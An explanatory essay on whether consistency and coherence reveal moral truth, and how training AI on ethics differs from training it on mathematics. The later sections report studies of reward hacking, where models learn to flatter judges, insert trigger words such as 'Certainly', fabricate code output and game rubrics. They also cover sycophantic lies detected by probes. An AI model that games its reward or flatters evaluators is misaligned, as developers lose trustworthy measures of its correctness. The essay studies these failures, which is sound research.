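The objection applies less to the theorems about populations, because they use few concepts. Hedonists and their opponents can both follow the argument about A, A+ and B without agreeing about what welfare is. But they must assume that a single number can express how well a life goes, and that these numbers can be compared between people. Someone who doubts that a scholar's life and a gardener's life can be placed on the same scale could reject the argument at the outset.

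People also have to translate when they apply a principle to a case. Suppose everybody accepted Gewirth's principle, and a government taxed the rich to pay for hospitals. A libertarian would call this interference with the taxpayers' freedom, while a socialist would say that refusing to fund the hospitals interferes with the patients' well-being. Isabelle could derive a verdict on the tax from either description, but the libertarian and the socialist would still disagree about which one to enter.

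## How much does consistency show about truth?

Isabelle proved that Gewirth's premises are consistent by finding a model of them with two possible worlds and one person. This method cannot work for the Peano axioms. They imply that counting never ends and never returns to a number it has already passed, so every model of them is infinite, and no program can build an infinite model and inspect it. Some moral views are therefore much easier to check for consistency than arithmetic, although people who contrast mathematics with ethics often mention consistency checks as unique to mathematics.

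### Which subject is easier to check?

Suppose someone makes three judgements about the friend who was moving house:

1. If staying at home broke a promise, it was wrong.
2. Staying at home broke a promise.
3. Staying at home was not wrong.

These three judgements are built from two simple sentences, "staying at home broke a promise" and "staying at home was wrong". Each sentence can be true or false, which gives four combinations. None of the four makes all three judgements true, so the judgements are inconsistent. If the person drops the third, the other two are true when both simple sentences are true, so they are consistent and nobody can derive a contradiction from them.

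The same method works for any finite list of this kind. A list built from 20 simple sentences has about a million combinations. One built from 300 has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, but programs have ways to skip most of them.

Arithmetic has no such method. Clarke-Doane's imagined computer, which searches for a proof of 0 = 1, would eventually stop if the Peano axioms were inconsistent, but it could never confirm that they are consistent. In 2011 Edward Nelson, who doubted mathematical induction, announced a proof that the axioms are inconsistent. Terence Tao found an error within days, and Nelson withdrew the proof. A correct proof would have settled the question, but the failure of this one did not show that the axioms are consistent.

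Mathematicians can prove that the Peano axioms are consistent if they assume something the axioms do not prove. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a form of induction that continues past the whole numbers to certain infinite ones. Someone who seriously doubted the axioms might doubt this induction too. Most mathematicians are instead confident that the axioms are consistent because they seem true of the ordinary whole numbers and because people have used them for over a century without finding a contradiction.

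The three judgements about the promise were easy to check for consistency because they had so little content. A principle about every promise covers an unlimited number of cases, and no program can decide, for every set of such principles, whether it is consistent. A moral theory that includes all of Peano arithmetic is at least as hard to check as arithmetic. Strong theories are hard to check in either subject, and mathematicians use much stronger ones than moral philosophers do.

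### Consistent and false

A theory can also be consistent and false. If the Peano axioms are consistent, adding the claim that they are inconsistent produces such a theory.

Someone who believed this theory would think that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If we asked whether 0, 1, 2 or any other particular number was the one, they would do the calculation and correctly answer no, but they could always say that the number is further on. They would never contradict themselves, because no proof can go through infinitely many numbers one at a time.

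If a theory of arithmetic is consistent, some of the claims it proves must be true. For example, if it proves that a particular program never stops, then the program never stops. Otherwise the theory could also prove by calculation that the program stops, and it would contradict itself. Consistency would give ethics similar protection against false claims if there were particular moral verdicts that nobody could coherently reject.

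The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who seems to reject even the most obvious normative truths. This Caligula values making other people suffer above everything else. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly, and has no values that conflict with this one.

A moral realist will say that Caligula's moral beliefs, like the strange theory of arithmetic, are consistent but false. On this view, he ought not to torture anyone, even though no amount of reflection would lead him to see that.

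Sharon Street, who developed the evolutionary argument against moral realism, is a constructivist. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the facts. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) notes that her theory is supposed to avoid substantive moral assumptions and still allow people to be wrong about their own reasons. For example, a man who values his health above all but thinks he has good reason to smoke is probably wrong, given his own values. But Street thinks Caligula is making no mistake, because his values give him reason to torture people. She also thinks our values give us reason to stop him.

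Street argues that such people seem more alien than mistaken once we imagine them in detail. Some also turn out to be less coherent than they first appear. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his own pain except when it will come on a future Tuesday. Richard Chappell discusses a version of the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) in which the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged for that day. His earlier preferences conflict with his later ones, but Caligula's can stay the same over time.

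Followers of Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. They think anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to respecting other people. If they are right, consistency can reveal more in ethics than in arithmetic. But they need an argument for this commitment that Caligula could not escape by rejecting a premise, as the selfish man could escape Gewirth's.

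Gibbard has a different anti-realist view, on which moral judgements express plans. When we say that Caligula ought not to torture people, we express a plan not to torture people even if we had his desires. We can say this without claiming that he has missed a fact.

The example of Caligula does not refute Street's view, because she accepts what it implies about him. But her view makes the truth about what matters whatever a person would conclude on reflection, and Joe Carlsmith worries in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* that this leaves moral inquiry too unconstrained. A person's reflection could lead to "maximize bricks!", and if it stayed there, that would be the right answer. And since two coherent people can have opposite values, the coherence of someone else's values gives us no reason to adopt them.

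### A formula for reflective equilibrium

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered with a model simple enough to run on a computer. Their imaginary thinker has a set of judgements and a theory made up of one or more principles. The model gives each combination of the two a score:

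Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

Each of the three parts is 1 minus the square of a penalty:

- For account, the penalty is 1 point for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the thinker has not accepted, all divided by the number of questions under discussion.
- For systematicity, it is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory.
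- For faithfulness, it is 1 point for each starting judgement that the thinker has dropped or reversed, again divided by the number of questions.

The thinker picks the theory that scores best with the current judgements, then the judgements that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

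Their main example has seven sentences. We can think of the first two as rival moral principles and the other five as verdicts on cases. Principle 1 implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. Principle 2 implies verdicts 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. These are the highest-scoring results for four starting points:

| Starting judgements | Best theory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Principle 1 | 1 |
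| 2, 3, 4, 5 | Principle 1 | 0.998 |
| 3, 4, 5, not 6, 7 | Principle 1 | 0.998 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Principle 1 or Principle 2 | 0.992 |

The second thinker starts with a contradiction, because principle 2 implies that verdict 4 is false. She resolves it by giving up the principle. The fourth thinker has equally good reason to adopt either principle, so the program chooses at random.

Of 500 runs with random starting judgements, 95% ended in a state with the highest possible score. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights in the formula instead, 88% of runs did. So the process usually finds the most coherent position available from the thinker's starting point.

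Three of the four thinkers in the table end up with principle 1 alone, but all four started with verdicts 3, 4 and 5, the ones that principle 1 implies. The example is symmetrical, so someone who started with verdicts 5, 6 and 7 would adopt principle 2 and also score a perfect 1. She and the first thinker would contradict each other, but the formula doesn't measure truth, and neither could improve her score by changing her mind. Beisbart and colleagues wanted to show that philosophers can state the method precisely. They succeeded, and their precision also makes it easy to see how much depends on the starting point.

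Groups face the same difficulty. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly hard to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### Do language models contradict themselves about morality?

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in the moral judgements of three small language models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

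Each model answered all 36 questions. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into deontic logic. The researchers then compared each model's three answers for each scenario and ethical standpoint in pairs, for a total of 108 pairs.

They report contradiction rates as high as 78%. That figure comes from the deontological questions about the woman with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, their tables show conflicts in 19 of the 108 pairs, or about 18%, and Llama produced ten of those conflicts.

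Even 18% may be too high, because some of these conflicts are not contradictions. In one pair, Llama first wrote that whether it is right to lie to the mother depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, but both can be true. In another pair, Llama had called it "morally justifiable" to fund small library branches, and the translation turned this into an obligation, which conflicted with an answer that busy branches could come first. The original answers need not conflict, because two incompatible choices can both be permissible. The questions also differed in more than wording, since one was whether it was right to lie to the mother and another was whether it was right to tell her the truth.

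The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to translate moral prose into logic than of how often models contradict themselves. All three models are also far weaker than the best ones now available.

Even a better test would miss a mistake that a model makes every time, because comparing the model's answers can only expose errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of more advanced models into these inconsistent errors and systematic ones. They found that inconsistent errors make up a growing share of the total as tasks get harder and the models reason for longer.

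### Training a model on its own coherent answers

Other researchers have used coherence to get correct answers out of a model without giving it any. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It takes a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score:

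U = α × P − I

P stands for mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides the label of one claim, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. I is the number of logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled "true". α, which Wen and colleagues usually set at 50, is the weight given to P.

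They give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logically, only one claim in each pair can be true. A model that has learned what people mean by "harmless" can easily predict that honesty is more harmless than lying if it has seen that correct code is more harmless than cheating, so the labels that favour both honesty and correct code get a high score.

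The search starts with about eight random labels. It then takes one claim at a time, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled claims, fixes any conflicts, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

A Llama model trained on ICM's labels was 77.0% accurate at judging solutions to school maths problems, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. At picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the model trained on ICM's labels was 68.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for one trained on labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher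 on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

ICM fails when the model has no way of guessing what the labels are about. Wen and colleagues made up a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM could find coherent labels, but they matched this person's taste no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the success comes from mutual predictability, and so from what the model had already learned, rather than from the logical rules. Still, without the rules, the search on the helpfulness task nearly always gave every claim the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. On the misconceptions task, removing them did only moderate harm.

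Later work made the method look less remarkable. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) measured how much of the gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples could be closed by simpler methods. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of it, apparently because they show the model what the task is. Reusing the model's own answers as examples and enforcing consistency closed 83–100%. Making the training sets about 15 times larger raised accuracy by roughly 10 points when the labels were correct, but mostly did not improve the simple methods.

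Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, even with the same settings. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly below chance.

They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task revealed information about the answers. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, and the rule required them to have the same label. A model that had learned London was a capital would therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly without any information about that city. Only someone who already had the correct answers could have written this rule.

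In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on harder tests, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, they mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. They hoped the methods would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was about as confident about both. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial.

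One would expect this result if coherence can come from an ideology as well as from the truth. Someone who knows a person's views on taxes and gun control can often guess their view on abortion. Both a consistently liberal set of labels and a consistently conservative one are therefore easy to predict.

### When is coherence evidence of truth?

ICM worked despite starting from random labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, because the model gradually corrected them using its background knowledge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), offers a theory of why this happens. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model assigns to the whole set. They prove that favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when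 the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the true answers.

Making beliefs coherent helps when most of them are already right. If a person has ten beliefs about a subject and one conflicts with the other nine, giving it up is an improvement when the nine are true, but removes the only true belief when the nine are false and the tenth is true. Qiu and colleagues present their work as a formal account of reflective equilibrium, and the same point applies to ethics. A person with mostly sound moral judgements will probably improve them by making them coherent, while someone like Caligula will only become more consistent in his bad ones.

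Philosophers who defend reflective equilibrium generally accept that consistency alone does not show that a position is true. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. According to *Understanding* (2026), Catherine Elgin holds that an account must also be tied to the facts, and that otherwise it is a delusion.

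Coherence can also be evidence when none of the sources is very reliable, as long as they are independent. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis illustrated this in 1946 with witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Suppose a stolen car is equally likely to be any of ten colours. Each witness names the right colour 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness says the car was green, the chance that it was green is 40%. If a second witness independently says the same, the chance rises to 80%, because two witnesses who are both wrong will rarely name the same colour. A third witness who agrees raises it to 96%.

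The second witness adds no evidence if he is only repeating what he heard from the first. Independent witnesses also add none if they are all guessing blindly and so are right 10% of the time. The chance that the car was green stays at 10% however many say green.

Mathematicians can often meet both conditions, independence and reliability. Two people can calculate the same number by different methods, and others can check each person's record of getting calculations right. Independence is harder to find for the axioms of set theory, although Asperó and Schindler appeal to something like it when they point out that axioms from two lines of research agree about the Continuum Hypothesis.

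People often learn their ethical views from one another. A child in a slaveholding family in 1800 might have heard the same defence of slavery from her parents, her minister and the newspaper, but these were closer to one independent source than to three. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in such a family in South Carolina and became abolitionists, against their upbringing and their financial interests. Their agreement with people who had escaped from slavery was much better evidence than agreement among slaveholders.

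A sceptic can still ask whether any of these witnesses does better than chance. We can test how reliably a witness identifies colours by showing them cars whose colour we already know. A moral realist can run a similar test of moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements, and Street's evolutionary argument is meant to cast doubt on all of them at once.

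## How does training an AI on mathematics differ from training it on ethics?

Developers who train an AI model on mathematics have thousands of problems with known answers, and a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. Developers have no such answers for disputed moral questions, so they rely on scores from people or from other models.

### Rewarding answers that a program can test

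The standard way to train an AI on mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the AI attempts problems and a program checks its answers and rewards the correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3. The model DeepSeek-R1 then made the method popular.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of training in four steps:

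1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because its choice of words is partly random.
2. A program tests each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's advantage, which equals (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

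Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from the mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433.

| Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Rad and colleagues infer that this kind of training strengthens ways of reasoning that a model already uses occasionally, but cannot be relied on to teach it to solve problems it never gets right.

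When a model is trained on mathematics, the grading program usually checks only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. Developers can avoid this by having the model write its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step.

Programs that check answers also make mistakes. A crude one may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the right one. But people can find such mistakes by doing the mathematics. When one group of researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to train on them, they found that 16.4% were right.

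### What replaces the test in ethics

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists ethical deliberation among the tasks that lack ground-truth answers for a program to check against. A moral realist can agree, since a moral question may have a right answer even if people haven't agreed on what it is.

One substitute is human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. That model then scores new answers by estimating what the raters would prefer, so raters who think eating meat is wrong will produce a different model from raters who think it is fine.

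Another substitute is a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. A judge model, meaning an AI model that scores another model's answers, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Here is a possible rubric for advising someone who promised to help a friend move house and would rather stay at home:

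| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Points out that the friend is relying on the promise | 4 |
| Asks whether the person has a good excuse | 3 |
| Suggests a way to make amends | 2 |
| Is polite | 1 |

An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 0.4. One that meets the other three but never mentions the friend's reliance gets 0.6, although it omits the most important point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that models can learn to make up for missing a critical point by satisfying easier criteria.

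Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained a model on mathematics and moral questions together, using a different kind of reward for each. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it symbolically with the correct one, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. A right answer earns 2.5 and any other answer loses 1. (The model can also gain or lose points for its format.)

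For an open-ended moral question, a judge model is given the question, the answer and some ethical criteria. The program then calculates how likely the judge is to reply "YES" (the answer meets the criteria) rather than "NO".

| Judge's confidence | Reward |
|---|---|
| "YES" is at least 2.7 times as likely as "NO" | 2.5 |
| Anything in between | −0.5 |
| "NO" is at least 1.6 times as likely as "YES" | −1 |

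The moral reward thus depends on the judge's confidence, so a judge that is confident but mistaken still gives the full reward. The judge was also a frozen copy of the kind of model that Wang and colleagues were training, so it was presumably no better at ethical judgement than that model was before training.

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied methods developed for mathematics to moral reasoning. They used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by human experts. Having GPT-5 judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to imitate its judgements. This judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on practical dilemmas and 69% of the time on questions about particular ethical theories. One model's score on the dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

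Zhang and colleagues expected good moral answers to be more varied than good mathematical ones, because people can approach a dilemma from different ethical standpoints. In most of the cases they examined, the moral answers were less varied. A rubric rewards every answer for covering the same list of points, which would make high-scoring answers alike whether or not the list was a good one. The similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that there is one best way to think about a dilemma, as a realist might conclude.

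### When half of the rewarded answers are wrong

Suppose a quarter of a model's moral answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 400 answers, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, so half of the answers it rewards are wrong.

These error rates are realistic. Gupta and Joshi report that on a standard set of mathematics problems, one judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers to the same problems but accepted no wrong ones.

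Training with such a judge can still improve the model. Rad and colleagues show that if the judge's mistakes are random, improvement depends on whether it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In the example, the judge accepts 45% of all answers, which gives right answers an average advantage of 0.90 and wrong ones an average of −0.30, so right answers become more common. Once 90% of the answers are right, fewer than 4% of the rewarded ones are wrong.

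Experiments partly support this. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after its trainers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when they reversed none. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Judges do not usually make mistakes at random, though. Suppose instead that the judge accepts every wrong answer that opens by praising the user's thoughtfulness, and 30% of wrong answers do this. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but a flattering wrong answer now always has an advantage of 1.11, while a right answer's advantage still averages 0.90 because the judge rejects one in ten. Flattering wrong answers will eventually replace right ones. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts will rise from 30% towards 100%, and the model's rewards will go up as its answers get worse.

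The outcome would be milder if praise guaranteed acceptance for right answers too. The model would learn to flatter, and every answer would then get the same reward, so the model would stop learning which answers were right.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced both outcomes by breaking a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin their answers with it and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but they stopped improving too early. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64%, compared with 86% for a sound checker.

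When the magic word was "python", the models started to write computer code and make up its output. One gave about −33.05 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Accuracy fell below 1%. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse like this even if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer at the start of training.

Models also exploit judges that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept as a correct answer. But faulty tests do not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that programming tests that passed some wrong programs did not lead the model to write more of them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether a model can discover and reproduce what triggers a grading mistake.

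Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rubrics for medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals during training, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge model were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

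A better judge did not solve the whole problem. When other models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the ones the model gave before training. Training had made its answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. A moral rubric could easily have the same fault, since it is easier to reward an answer for mentioning a consideration than for giving it the right weight.

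### Can anyone measure a moral judge's error rate?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". In medicine, researchers could in principle settle many of the panel's disagreements with the judge by finding out what happens to patients, but they have no similar way to settle whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers to the question of whether eating meat is permissible. Half say it is permissible and half say it is wrong. The judge accepts every answer that says it is permissible and rejects the rest. Its error rate is 0% if eating meat is permissible and 100% if it is wrong. Nobody can work out which rate is correct without first answering the moral question, and the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey were almost evenly divided on it.

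Researchers can measure how often a judge model agrees with people or with a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time. That figure measures how well the small model imitates GPT-5, but not how often GPT-5 is right.

Some of a moral judge's mistakes are easy to measure. If a rubric asks whether an answer mentions that a friend is relying on a promise, people can check the judge's verdict by reading the answer. They can also test the judge on cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. But a judge that handles those cases well may still be unreliable on disputed ones, and checking whether a rubric has the right criteria and weights requires moral judgement.

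Mathematics has an advantage over ethics even when nobody supplies the answers. In one method, the training program treats the model's most common answer to a problem as the correct one. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the most common answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The rewards can be right more often than the most common answer because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the correct answer is 12 and a model's eight attempts are 15, 15, 7, 9, 10, 18, 20 and 31, the program wrongly rewards the two 15s but correctly gives no reward to the other six.

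A yes-or-no moral question lacks this protection because it has only one wrong answer. If most attempts say "yes" and the truth is "no", every attempt gets the wrong reward.

The method also breaks down in mathematics if training goes on long enough. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the rewards themselves kept rising. Researchers have fixed this by requiring a Lean proof of the most common answer before rewarding it, a check that has no equivalent in ethics. One model trained this way averaged 35.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 after training on the correct answers.

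### How good are models at mathematics and at moral reasoning?

Training with correct rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from about 5% to 76%. Gains like this can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a related model's score on the same test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems when shown only the first 60% of each. But memorisation cannot explain the proofs of open problems that models produced in 2026.

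Wang and colleagues tested several models on school mathematics and moral questions, asking each question in several versions. GPT-5.2 got 97% of the mathematics questions right and 83% of the moral ones. It got every version right for 81% of the mathematics questions but only 29% of the moral ones. Another model graded the open-ended versions, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grader.

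Researchers disagree about how well models do on MoReBench. In a sample of 100 of its cases, strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 70% against the experts' rubrics, and several small models scored between 53% and 59%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think these figures make models look worse than they are. A good answer to a dilemma does not have to mention every relevant consideration, so they asked the models to write a rubric for each case, as the human experts had done. The strong models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the points in the human ones and often added points that the humans had left out.

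Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

This is a large change to come from rewording the criteria. If correcting an answer key raised scores on a mathematics test by 18 points, anyone could confirm the correction by working through the problems. The rewritten rubrics follow the benchmark's rule more closely, which is a reason to prefer the higher scores. But the rule is a decision about what a good moral analysis looks like, and people who disagree about it cannot settle their disagreement by calculation.

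Zhu and Lazar's comparison of rubrics also barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the human experts' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing relevant considerations seems fairly easy, and the comparison does not test weighing them, which Ross thought was the hard part.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over to others?

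Training a model on mathematics may not improve its moral reasoning, because skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to uncheckable ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

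This is evidence against easy transfer, although Kapoor and colleagues did not test moral reasoning. Their reviewers could at least agree that the papers were bad. An essay on whether to eat meat is just as open-ended, but experts who agree that it is well argued may still disagree about whether its conclusion is true.

Wang and colleagues tried to use checkable questions directly to help with open-ended ones. They paired open-ended dilemmas with versions that a program can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model gets a lower reward on the open-ended version, their method increases the push towards answers that the judge rewards. If it gets a higher reward there, it may be fooling the judge, so the method pushes in the opposite direction.

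With this method, the model got every version right for 48% of moral questions of a kind it had not trained on, up from 15%. In another experiment, on harmful requests, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a crude program that gave full marks to any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". With ordinary training, the model learned to earn full marks with answers that a stricter judge scored poorly. A model trained with the paired questions also earned full marks, but its answers were much safer.

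Their model trained on safety, ethics and mathematics at the same time, so these results do not show whether mathematics alone would have helped with ethics. The checkable moral questions also had obvious answers. A program can confirm that a model chose option B, but a person had to decide that B was right. In one open-ended example, a scientist could improve the chance of winning a grant by emphasising unverified, optimistic projections. The model recommends honesty, and most people would agree. The method seems to make a model apply widely shared moral views more reliably, which is valuable, but it gives no guidance on questions where people's views differ.

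Training can also make a model worse outside the subject being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model whose score on a school science test fell from 74% to 44% after training with a faulty checker.

### How do models represent ethical truth?

A model might treat moral and mathematical claims alike internally even though developers have to train it differently on each. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They used probes, which are simple programs that learn to tell true statements from false ones using only the numbers inside a model as it processes the statements.

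They collected statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" describes acceptable behaviour. |

For the ethical kind, the model received a description of an action followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

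A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of example also worked well on the other four. So a probe trained only on statements such as "99 < 100" could usually detect whether the model was processing a correct or incorrect moral verdict. The same probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on every kind of example could detect those lies too.

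Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some internal signals of truth that apply to every subject and others that apply to only one or a few. They also altered the internal numbers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether such signals affect its answers to factual questions. Strengthening most of the specific signals made the model slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas strengthening the general signal made it slightly worse. The general signal may therefore be useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model does not rely on it to avoid them.

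The ethical labels come from a dataset of commonsense judgements, which Ying and colleagues describe as "behaviors generally recognized as ethical". A probe that matches these labels may be detecting whether most people would agree with a verdict rather than whether it is true, so its success doesn't show that the model treats ethics as a body of truths, like logic. Most people would also agree with the simple statements about triangles and chromosomes, which could help explain why the probes carry over so well.

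If a model had been trained on the newspapers and sermons of a slaveholding society in 1800, with labels from the same society, a probe might have worked just as well while classing slave ownership as "not wrong". An anti-realist who thinks moral judgements express attitudes could also accept all the results, since a model that has learned which attitudes people share would presumably represent them somewhere.

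In other subjects, researchers can check whether a probe detects truth or popular opinion by testing it on statements that many people get wrong. For example, many people deny that 0.999… equals 1, but mathematicians can prove that it does. To run the same test in ethics, researchers would first have to agree on a list of moral claims that most people get wrong.

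## Could AI systems find moral truths that people cannot check?

An AI that was better than people at ethics would sometimes disagree with them, and people would need a way to tell its discoveries from its mistakes. If it concluded that eating meat was gravely wrong, the proof checker Lean could confirm that this followed from the AI's premises, but not that the premises were true. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several other ways to get trustworthy answers, but they disagree about whether any would work.

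### Arguments that may never end

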